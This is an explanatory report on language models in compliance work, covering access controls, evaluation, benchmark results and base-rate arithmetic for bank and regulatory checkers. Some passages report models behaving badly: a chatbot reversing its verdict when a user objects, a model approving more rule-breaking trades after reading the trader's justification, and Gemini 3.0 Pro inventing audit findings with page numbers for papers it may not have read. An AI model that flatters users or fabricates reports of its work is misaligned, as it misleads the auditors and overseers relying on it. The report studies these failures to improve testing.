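# Access controls and ongoing evaluation for AI systems used in governance and compliance decisions

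## What is a language model doing when it takes part in a compliance decision?

A compliance decision is a judgement on whether a person, organisation, document, transaction or product meets a rule, or an action that follows from that judgement. A bank makes one when it checks a loan application against its lending policy, and a financial supervisor makes one when it opens a case against a trader. Organisations now give parts of this work to language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This use needs safeguards such as access controls and evaluation. Access controls are the rules on who or what may read data, use a system or take an action, and the means of enforcing those rules. Evaluation means testing the system before anyone relies on it and for as long as they do. How much of each a system needs depends on what the model contributes to the decision, which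 varies a good deal.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate what text is likely to come next. It takes in text (a question, a policy, a loan file), computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure does not guarantee that the model applies a rule the way a calculator applies addition. Its answers are often very good, but people have to measure how good they are on a given task.

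The same question can also get different answers on two occasions. One reason is that the software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so a less probable answer sometimes comes up. An operator can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable fragment.

Answers still vary, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes with traffic, and the order in which the chips add numbers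 can change with it. When two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. A loan file could in principle get a different verdict depending on how many other people were using the server.

The same system can give different answers when it gets the same input again. To measure this run-to-run variation, Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics five times, at temperature zero and with the same instructions. Two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the questions on average, and 5.42% of the questions changed topic at least once. That hardly matters for a rough count of topics, but it might in accounts. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a paper on financial workflows, gives the example of a model that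 reports $1.05 million where the figure is $1.00 million, an error large enough to make auditors redo their work.

### One loan file, from arrival to record

Suppose a company applies for a bank loan, and the bank uses a model to check the application against its lending policy. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype of such a checker at Erste Bank in Austria. The case below follows its outline and adds what a live system would need.

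An account manager submits the application with its financial statements and details of collateral, and software converts the files into plain text. Access controls already apply at this stage because the files hold confidential client data. Most organisations would use role-based access control, which grants permissions according to a person's job role, so a corporate credit analyst can open the file but a cashier cannot. The checker should also be limited by least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. A program that reads loan files does not need to open payroll records or send payments. Erste Bank's prototype worked on real, non-anonymised client files, so the bank kept all processing inside the European Union and relied on a contract that bars the hosting company from training models on the data.

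**Software assembles the model's input.** The model has no direct access to the bank's archive. It receives only what is supplied by the harness, the software around a model that controls its input, the tools it can call and the checks on its actions. If the archive is large, the harness uses retrieval, which means fetching passages from a document store and adding them to the model's input. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook. If the harness fetches last year's threshold, the model can interpret it correctly and still return the wrong verdict. Voboril's design reduces this risk by having the model first turn the policy's 90 paragraphs into separate rules, which experts can inspect and correct before the model compares each one with the application. However, the policy refers to 38 other documents outside the project, and most of the checks that ended in "missing information" did so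 because the checker could not open a document that a rule referred to.

In the Erste Bank prototype, the model judges an application against each rule and returns a verdict and a justification. The verdict is "compliant", "non-compliant", "policy exception" (a permitted deviation that staff must document), "missing information" or "manual review required". A similar system for checking German company accounts, described in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), allows "yes", "no", "unclear" and "not applicable". Labels such as "unclear" let the model hand a case back instead of guessing. The Erste Bank prototype uses "compliant" both for rules the application satisfies and for rules that do not apply to it, so a reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell which of the two the model found.

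Testing before use mainly addresses this stage. Testers run the system on a set of cases and score its answers against reference labels, which are answers that usually come from human experts. A checker can make two kinds of error. It can pass something that breaks the rule, which is a missed violation, or flag something that doesn't, which is a false alarm.

A credit officer reviews the verdicts, along with the evidence, and decides whether to accept them. This safeguard depends on the officer's willingness to disagree. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, can weaken the safeguard.

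After the model produces its output, the bank approves the loan, refuses it or asks for the missing papers. If software carries out this step, an access control belongs between the model's output and the action. For instance, the lending system might reject any approval that lacks a named officer's authorisation.

The most important part of the bank's record is the action log, which shows what the system did. A model's written justification cannot serve as this log, because it is also generated text and may not match what the system did. A useful log shows which documents the harness fetched, which version of the model ran, what verdict it returned, and what the officer changed.

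### Advising, selecting and acting

A model in this workflow either advises a person, selects which cases a person sees, or acts itself.

When the model advises, the officer reads the whole file and also sees the model's verdict. Many professionals already work this way, though nobody designed the arrangement. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 people in law, healthcare and other fields in 2024. Because the tools lacked built-in safeguards, these professionals treated model output as an unverified draft and removed sensitive details before typing anything in. One corporate counsel, whose company had no formal AI policy yet, described working in a "gray area". The model's advisory role is unstable because it saves people little time if they must check everything. One analyst complained that the tool was "just adding to my 'auditing' workload". An organisation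 that wants to save time therefore has a strong reason to let the model decide what needs checking.

When an officer reads only the checks that the model did not pass, the model is selecting what gets reviewed. In Voboril's test the prototype marked 290 of 396 rule checks as compliant, which would leave 106 for the officer to read. If the model had missed a violation among the 290, the officer would not see it and would approve the loan in good faith. The officer would be recorded as making the decision, but the model would have decided that point. Telling the officer to be more careful would not help, because the officer would never have seen the check. Someone would also have to read a sample of the checks that the model passed.

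Selection also distorts what the bank learns about its system. Officers see false alarms and can correct them, which leaves a record, but nobody sees the violations the system misses. A bank that judges its checker by how often officers overrule it will therefore learn about the false alarms and almost nothing about the misses.

The share of cases that people review can depend on technical details that few managers would think to ask about. Yorke tested eight configurations of the same model, with different instructions and output formats and with accuracy between 68.2% and 70.3%. The same rule, applied to each configuration, referred any answer that scored below 0.99 to a person. It referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration. Some of that spread comes from how the software extracted the score. In configurations where the model wrote text before its answer,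 the software could read the score at a point before the answer appeared. But an organisation could easily install such a rule, and its reviewers would then see one case in a hundred or two in five without the organisation having chosen either rate.

When the model acts, it takes a step itself, such as requesting a document, closing an alert or blocking a payment. Systems that do this are often agents, a word *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses for AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary workflows by the loop they run in. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the outcome, and the model chooses what to do next. A fixed workflow would check a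 loan file against its list of rules and stop. An agent might notice that a balance sheet is missing, search the archive for it, write to the applicant and then run the check again. The agent needs a permission for each of these steps, and it can act on a wrong judgement before anyone has read it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has reminded firms that legal responsibility remains with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

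A system can have different roles at different steps of a compliance process. If it closes low-risk alerts by itself, ranks the others for an analyst and drafts a recommendation on each of those, it needs the safeguards for all three roles.

### Where organisations use such systems

The best adoption figures come from finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the firms, 57% were piloting or using AI to detect fraud, 54% to assess credit risk, and 52% to counter money laundering and verify customers' identity. Also, 52% of firms were using or piloting agents, as were 28% of regulators. These figures cover AI of every kind, including statistical models that banks have run for years, so they overstate the use of language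 models in compliance work, though it is hard to say by how much. In an earlier UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models (the large general-purpose models that include language models) made up only 17% of AI uses, but by the time of the Cambridge survey, 71% of firms had adopted generative AI for some purpose.

One established use is checking documents against internal policy, as in the loan example. In the Cambridge survey, 138 firms were piloting or using AI for regulatory compliance itself, including 63% of the firms with mature AI programmes and 34% of the others. Compliance Week's *AI use cases in compliance* (2026) reports that compliance departments also build internal chatbots to answer staff questions about the rules.

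In financial crime, banks' monitoring software produces alerts about suspicious transactions, and someone must decide which alerts to investigate. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-Investigator AI, a system that divides anti-money-laundering work among agents for planning, detection and validation. Another model judges the output, and a person oversees the result. Much of the work the paper surveys consists of research prototypes and vendors' products, which are weak evidence of what banks use every day.

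Supervisors use AI as well. In the Cambridge survey, 31% of regulators were piloting or using it to watch markets for misconduct, and 27% to supervise anti-money-laundering controls. In October 2026 the FCA announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wants agents to help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence while specialists continue to make the difficult judgements. The agents appear to be advising under this plan, but they would be selecting if they also determined which cases count as difficult. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission is building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig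 Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

Little research exists on tools that help organisations check whether their own AI systems comply with AI law. Yorke cites one study, by Tao and colleagues, which compared tools for compliance with the EU's AI Act and found that they differed in what they covered and in the guidance they gave. Two companies with similar systems could therefore reach different conclusions about their duties by using different tools.

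Governments also use models to sort evidence, well before anyone makes a decision. The UK is developing a tool named Consult that extracts themes from responses to public consultations and shows them to policymakers on a dashboard. Here the model selects arguments rather than cases. No single label determines an individual's rights, but a minister who reads the dashboard sees the model's themes and their proportions, and may never learn of an objection that the model filed under the wrong theme.

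### Good enough, still good enough, and who can tell

Whether a system is good enough depends on how it is used. A loan checker that misses one violation in ten may be useful to an officer who reads every file anyway, but it may be unacceptable if the officer skips the files it marks "compliant".

Good test results can also become unreliable through drift, a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the cases it receives. This can happen when the model's supplier releases a new version, the bank rewrites its policy, or a new type of borrower starts to apply. (The title *LLM Output Drift* uses the word more loosely, for differences between repeated runs.) The usual safeguard is a fixed test set, a stored set of cases with known answers that the organisation runs again after every change and at set intervals. This can reveal changes in the system but not in the applicants, since the stored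 cases stay the same. Run-to-run variation also makes small changes in the system hard to detect. If two identical runs already disagree on nearly 3% of answers, a difference of that size after an update may be due to this variation alone.

Someone must also be able to verify all this. Assurance means gathering and examining evidence that justifies relying on a system for a stated use, and different organizations often hold that evidence. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. One organization can be both, as Erste Bank would be if it put its checker into service, but the bank would still depend on a model that Anthropic developed and another company hosts. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms had built internal workflows on outside models in this way. While 38% of regulators place the main responsibility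 for the result on the regulated firm, only 18% of the firms and 16% of AI vendors agree.

Whoever does the checking needs records, and these are easy to lose. Yorke's experiment originally covered 17 configurations, but usable labels and scores survived for eight after someone deleted the cloud environment that held the raw outputs.

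## How well do language models judge compliance?

The best language models score compliance much as legal experts do when the documents are short and contain everything an assessor needs. Most of the evidence comes from such documents, because real compliance files are confidential and expert labels are expensive. The few tests on real files are small or count only some of the errors. Several experiments also suggest that a model can reach the right verdict by a method that would fail on other files.

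### Agreement with legal experts

In the most direct test, *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models could judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Providers must assess whether such a system complies before they put it on the EU market, at an estimated cost of €7,500 per system. Almost no real documentation is public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. The excerpts cover eight uses and five articles of the Act, on risk management (Article 9), data governance (Article 10), record-keeping (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The researchers prompted the model to make a third of the excerpts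 compliant and to include subtle violations in the rest.

Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then scored the excerpts, with three people scoring each one. A score of 1 meant a very low probability that the system complied with the article, and 5 a very high one. Ten models received the same excerpts, the text of the article and nearly the same instructions. Unlike the human experts, they could not look anything up. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

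Their main measure is quadratically weighted kappa. A simple percentage of matching answers would treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, and it would give credit for lucky matches. Weighted kappa squares the gap between the two scores, so a one-point gap costs 1 and a four-point gap costs 16. It then compares the average cost with what one would expect if somebody shuffled the model's scores at random among the excerpts:

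κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 0.863, so its squared gaps were about 14% of the chance level. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst with 0.624, or about 38% of the chance level. The table also gives the mean error (the average gap in points, without squaring) and shows how often each model scored above or below the experts' median.

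| Model | Weighted kappa | Mean error (points) | Above experts | Below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
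| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than one point away from the experts on only 7 of the 120 excerpts. That is impressive, but kappa is a lenient measure for pass-or-fail decisions. When Marino and colleagues convert the scores to a yes or no, they draw the line between 3 and 4. A model that gives a 4 where the experts gave a 3 has therefore passed a file that the experts would not have passed, but kappa gives this one-point disagreement the smallest penalty.

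Small errors matter more when they all go the same way. The o3 mini model scored above the experts' median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%, so a firm that used it would miss violations much more often than it raised false alarms. Five of the ten models were lenient on average, scoring above the experts, and the other five scored below. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average excess over the experts from 0.458 to 0.125 of a point, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, meaning it became worse at telling good files from bad ones.

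### What the models are scored against

The experts did not agree very well with each other. Marino and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles several raters, and got 0.651, so the experts disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance. On one excerpt about credit scoring, they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 for compliance with Article 9. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would receive the maximum penalty even though one of the three experts gave the same score.

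Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently harsh and the other consistently generous. Leaving them out would raise alpha to 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them in to avoid choosing their experts after seeing the results. I think this was broadly the right choice for compliance teams too, because a firm cannot choose its assessor.

The "correct" answer here is the median of three experts' scores, so a gap of one or two hundredths between the top models means very little. These labels also can't be used to show that a model is better than the experts, because every departure from the median counts as an error. Marino and colleagues used 60 of the excerpts to test whether a model could substitute for one of the experts, by checking whether its scores came closer to the remaining experts' scores than that expert's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three experts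 in the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

Some answer keys are wrong. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four models on six workflows from regulated firms. In one case, the figures fell below every statutory threshold, but the answer key listed them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it gave the same wrong answer as the key. The test had passed every automatic check, and the error was found only because one of the results looked implausible.

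### Knowing the law

*AIReg-Bench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a rerun with newer ones. The closest thing to one is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which put 110 open questions about the Act to eight systems and marked each answer against a checklist. With retrieval, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, met every checklist item on about 89% of the questions. An unnamed search-based system from early 2025 did so on 71%. Five of the eight systems were purpose-built assistants, and the best two were no more accurate than GPT-5.5 with retrieval. Another model marked the answers, though a human reviewer agreed with it on all 50 sampled judgements.

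One of the hardest questions was also among the most realistic. It described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply for the local government, licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The checklist included the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Answers failed in 39 of 48 judgements, and the best system overall left out the deployer's duties. Two other questions had even higher failure rates, mainly because the systems answered "not necessarily" where the answer key gave a clear "no". Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the question-writer's taste.

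Models also do well in professional exams. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models the official sample papers for four certificates in privacy and AI governance, without reference materials. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and GPT-5 averaged 91.3%; a score of roughly 83% to 85% guarantees a pass. The paper concludes that three models scored above 90% on all four exams, but its results show that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 86.7% on US privacy law. The ten models were weaker on some topics, averaging 66% on state privacy laws and 46% on emerging technologies.

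These exams are good evidence that models know a lot of law, but a model could pass every one and still be poor at noticing that a case folder lacks a risk analysis. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and four possible answers, one of which is right. A case officer has to reach a decision without a list of answers, using a folder in which the decisive fact may be missing, out of date or buried in an annex.

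Commercial and public tools for checking compliance with the AI Act mostly leave out this harder work. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Ten check whether a system is high-risk, which a short questionnaire can handle. Articles 9 to 15, which include all five articles in *AIReg-Bench*, require evidence about data, logs, testing and oversight, so only four or five tools cover each one. In 48 reports from eight questionnaire-based tools, an average of 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may". Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools could create "a false sense of compliance".

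Only two of the 12 tools use AI, so the study provides little evidence about language models in general. It records one worrying conversation in which a chatbot classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Virgolin and colleagues tested this kind of pressure more systematically by telling each system that its answer might contain hallucinations (made-up content) and inviting it to answer again. GPT-5.5 stayed at 89% with retrieval but dropped from 89% to 85% with web search. The older search-based system improved, apparently because its first answers were poor.

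### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A compliance checker should change its verdict when the rule changes. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this by deleting the rule from the model's input and leaving the case unchanged. The four general-purpose models they tested, all older models with downloadable weights, judged 90% to 92% of cases correctly when given the rule. Deleting it changed only 5% to 8% of their verdicts. Substituting a rule from an unrelated field changed 8% to 12%, and replacing "must" with "must not" changed 6% to 14%.

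The models did use the rules in some cases, but in many others the description of what a company did was enough to reach the right verdict. In the small set of cases where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one, substituting an unrelated rule changed at least 73% of verdicts. The standard prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, which may sometimes have removed the important clause. Still, the basic finding fits a result from *AIReg-Bench*. When Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the Act from GPT-4o, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, which is still higher than o3 mini's kappa with the text.

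This matters most to an organisation whose rules are unusual or have just changed. Suppose a bank lowers the amount above which a loan needs collateral. A checker that relies on what lending policies usually require would keep passing the loans it passed before, and a test of typical cases would not reveal the problem.

Current models can also rely on the wrong clues. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on computer-generated trading records. The models had to decide whether a marked record belonged to a pattern of market manipulation, such as spoofing (placing large orders and then cancelling them). Each model received an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of manipulative records that the model flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right).

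In one version of the test, the traders' names hinted at their roles. When neutral names were used for the same trades, F1 fell by 8.0 percentage points for Astra, 10.1 for Kimi, 13.5 for Claude Fable and 18.1 for DeepSeek, leaving the four models with scores between 60.6% and 70.9%. Part of their earlier performance had come from clues that a real manipulator would be unlikely to provide.

A much simpler statistical classifier scored 89.2% on the same records, but it had the advantage of training on 900 labelled examples from the same generator, while the language models had seen none. The labels also favoured it in places. For one type of manipulation, the labels depended on when a trading period ended, which the records did not show. The absolute scores may therefore understate what the language models could do with real market data, but the labels do not explain the drop, since they were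 the same under both sets of names.

Luo and colleagues also had the models audit 256 orders from simulated traders, half of which broke a rule or a limit on the account. Claude Fable accepted 6% of the bad orders when it saw the rules, the account and the order, and 15% when it also saw the trader's written justification. An explicit instruction to check the order brought this down to 2%. The other three models showed no clear effect of this kind. Loan applications and technical documentation contain many justifications by people who want approval, so a firm should test whether its checker has this weakness.

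A model may even report on evidence it does not have. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 60% of the errors in two "small" batches, but only 4 of 144 in six "large" ones. For the large batches it invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. Parekh and colleagues attribute the drop to batch size. That seems an unlikely cause, because the model found 15 of 21 errors in a "small" batch of seven papers, and the large batches held eight each. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses and may have failed to get them, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge.

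The study covers one model and one run of each condition, so it is weak evidence about the effect of document load. It is better evidence that a model can produce a complete-looking audit of papers it may not have read. A simple safeguard is to have software search the source for each passage the model quotes and reject any finding whose quotation is missing. This catches invented findings but not problems the model overlooks. Even in the batches that worked, the model missed half of the planted edits that reversed the meaning of the text, such as changing "robust" to "fragile".

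### From test files to real ones

A generated test file usually has one planted fault and is otherwise in good order, while real files are untidy throughout. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows how much this difference can matter in a neighbouring field, checking AI-written clinical notes for missing facts. One checker raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes in a constructed test. With the same settings, it flagged 44.2% of the notes from real use in which reviewers had found nothing missing. Some of those flags were probably correct, since the real notes were less complete than the constructed ones and the reviewers had not found every gap. Still, anyone who planned staffing from the first figure would have had about seven times as many of these notes to check as expected.

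The Erste Bank prototype is valuable because it ran on real loan applications. Voboril tested it on 11 applications in which staff had already identified 13 policy exceptions, and it marked 11 of the 13 correctly. In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it. In the other, it could not tell whether the covenants (conditions the borrower must meet) listed at the end of the file belonged to the new loan or an older one, which is an ordinary problem in real loan files that an exam would not test.

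The prototype also found problems that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral and an empty section on environmental and social risk. But finding 11 of 13 known exceptions is a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 96% for the true detection rate. People had already noticed all 13, so the test can't measure how many exceptions the bank's staff and the model would both miss. Voboril reports that the prototype tends to flag too much, but an expert reviewed only selected findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Every application had at least one known exception, so the test also didn't show how the prototype handles a clean file.

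Tests of a model's compliance judgments need to treat verdicts such as "missing information" carefully. *CTRAG* (2026), a system that retrieves passages and checks them against requirements, had low recall on non-compliant cases and labeled many of the ones it missed "no evidence". A firm that treats this label as harmless will miss some of its violations.

*ComplianceNLP* (2026) reports the largest trial on live work among these studies. Its system, which looks for gaps between new regulations and a firm's existing policies, ran alongside manual review for four months and processed 9,847 regulatory updates. About 90.7% of its flags were correct, and it found an estimated 96.0% of the gaps. It also found 24 gaps that manual review had not yet flagged. The 96.0% estimate assumes the system missed only the 47 gaps that manual review caught and it did not, so the true figure is lower if both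 overlooked some.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose 2% of an organisation's 10,000 files are in breach, and its checker catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant files. It catches 180 of the 200 files in breach and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 compliant ones. Reviewers therefore receive 670 flags, of which 180, or about 27%, are correct.

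The same checker looks very different when the share of files in breach changes:

| Files in breach | True flags | False alarms | Missed violations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 20 | 27% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 100 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 500 | 95% |

In general, if p is the share of files in breach, d the share of breaches that the checker detects and f the share of compliant files that it wrongly flags, then:

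share of flags that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, f matters far more than d. If 2% of files are in breach, improving detection from 90% to 99% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would increase it to 65%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the checker in the example is right on 94.9% of files, while a program that passed every file would be right on 98%.

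A 27% hit rate may still be useful, since reviewers read 670 files instead of 10,000 and find 180 of the 200 breaches. But a vendor who tests on a set that is half violations can truthfully report that 95% of flags are right, while the buyer's rate will be closer to 27%. Half of the *ReguSim* records were manipulative, for example. With neutral names, Claude Fable had recall and precision of about 75% each, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of the innocent records. If only 2% of records were manipulative, about 6% of its flags would be right.

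Sorting money-laundering alerts has this problem because few alerts turn out to be suspicious. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model working without retrieved evidence caught 60% of the suspicious alerts, and only 31% of its flags were right. Gaps were more common in the *ComplianceNLP* trial, at about one for every eight updates, judging by its figures, which helps to explain how nine flags in ten could be right.

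An organisation can do this calculation only if it knows roughly what share of its files are in breach. Past flags don't include the violations that were missed, so people have to read a random sample of all the files. If 2% are in breach, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten violations.

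## What should be tested before a system is put to use?

Before using a compliance system, an organisation should test the complete system on cases like its own, and decide before the test what result would be good enough. One accuracy score is not enough to justify using the system, because two versions can have the same score and give different people different answers, and a model's score in one piece of software may not hold in another.

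### Same accuracy, different answers

Different configurations of a model can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual cases. Yorke tested eight configurations of GPT-4o on questions to British prime ministers. They differed in ways that an organisation might settle without much thought, such as whether the prompt included worked examples or an instruction to reason before answering. Their accuracy against topic labels from human coders differed by only about two percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the configurations disagreed on the topic of 24.3% of the questions.

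This is possible because accuracy counts right answers without recording which ones they are. Two classifiers that are each right on 70 cases out of 100 may be right on the same 70. They may also share only 40 of them, in which case they disagree on the other 60. Yorke's counts imply the following breakdown of the 1,199 questions that have a label from every configuration:

| Result across the eight configurations | Questions | Share |
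|---|---|---|
| All gave the human coders' topic | 717 | 59.8% |
| All gave the same topic, but not the coders' | 191 | 15.9% |
| They disagreed, and some matched the coders | 215 | 17.9% |
| They disagreed, and none matched the coders | 76 | 6.3% |

If these were compliance verdicts, the 215 cases in the third row would be the most awkward, because whether someone got the right verdict would depend on how a technician had set up the software. Some of the disagreement is reasonable. When one MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the human coders and five configurations filed the question under law and crime, while the other three configurations filed it under social welfare. An arguable topic label does little harm, but a bank has to either grant a loan or refuse it.

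Chance explains only part of the disagreement. Repeat runs with an unchanged configuration disagreed on 2.78% of labels, while each alternative configuration disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. The repeat runs were done about five months after the main experiment, using a model name that does not specify a fixed version, so changes to the model may account for some of the gap.

The 191 questions in the second row show a risk in the popular safeguard of accepting an answer when several runs or prompts agree on it. All eight configurations use the same model, so they can share its mistakes. Keeping only the 908 questions on which they agreed raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. The figures imply that it was right on only about 40% of the 291 questions left out. An organisation can fairly report the 79.0% if it also reports that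 about a quarter of the cases were left out, and if somebody deals with them.

Rules that refer uncertain answers to a person need the same scrutiny. The rule that referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers was useful in the default configuration, where it referred 36.0% and the rest were 83.6% accurate. In the configuration that reasoned step by step, it referred only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for all answers. The rule did almost nothing there, although the organisation would nominally have had human review of uncertain cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a better way to choose such a rule. Experts check a set of pilot answers, and the method picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers below a chosen limit. The experts must check answers that the rule would release,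 since accuracy over all answers can be quite different.

Yorke studied one older model on one task with 21 possible answers, so nobody should expect the same percentages from a loan checker. But the tests are easy to copy. An organisation can run the same cases several times, run them again under a few plausible alternative set-ups, and list every case whose verdict changes.

### The same model in five harnesses

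The harness, the software around the model, can matter as much as the choice of model. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated retail bank whose 40-section manual paraphrases EU rules on consumer credit, payments, investor protection, data protection and money laundering. Simulated customers asked to withdraw from a loan, reclaim a fee or dispute a payment. When the right answer was no, a scripted second message pressed the model to make an exception. There were 39 situations, each in two wordings and with or without added pressure on the model, which makes 156 cases. Four models with downloadable weights handled every case in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations:

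- **Pipeline:** the bank's software runs every lookup in advance and hands the model a case file. The model returns a list of actions and a message to the customer.
- **Tool loop:** the model calls one tool at a time and sees each result before choosing the next step. The full manual is in its input.
- **Policy by search:** the same loop, but the model can see the manual only through a search tool that returns two sections at a time.
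- **Long memory:** the tool loop, with 80 harmless entries of customer history added to the input.
- **Reviewer:** the tool loop, but a second copy of the same model approves or blocks each message and each action that would change something.

Huyut scored the conversations with ordinary code that read the action log and the messages. A conversation counted as a violation if the model did or disclosed something the manual forbids, and as an over-refusal if the model failed to do something the manual requires. The table shows the share of cases with neither fault.

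| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | 84.6% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Policy by search | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Long memory | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
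| Gap between best and worst (points) | 8.3 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The averages in the last column are close together, but Qwen was the best of the four models with a reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the policy. A bank that chose Qwen for its 93.6% and then put the manual behind a search tool would have mishandled about 18% of these cases instead of 6%. With 156 cases per cell, the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Still, a buyer can't assume that a published score will be the same in a different harness, and checking takes little effort.

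The reviewer was the most effective single change, reducing violations from 9.6% in the plain tool loop to 6.4%. Over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it, although Huyut had predicted that a reviewer would block more legitimate requests. Adding the reviewer required about 1.8 times as much input text. Search did harm mainly when it returned no relevant section, with violations in 17.1% of those conversations and 10.3% of the others.

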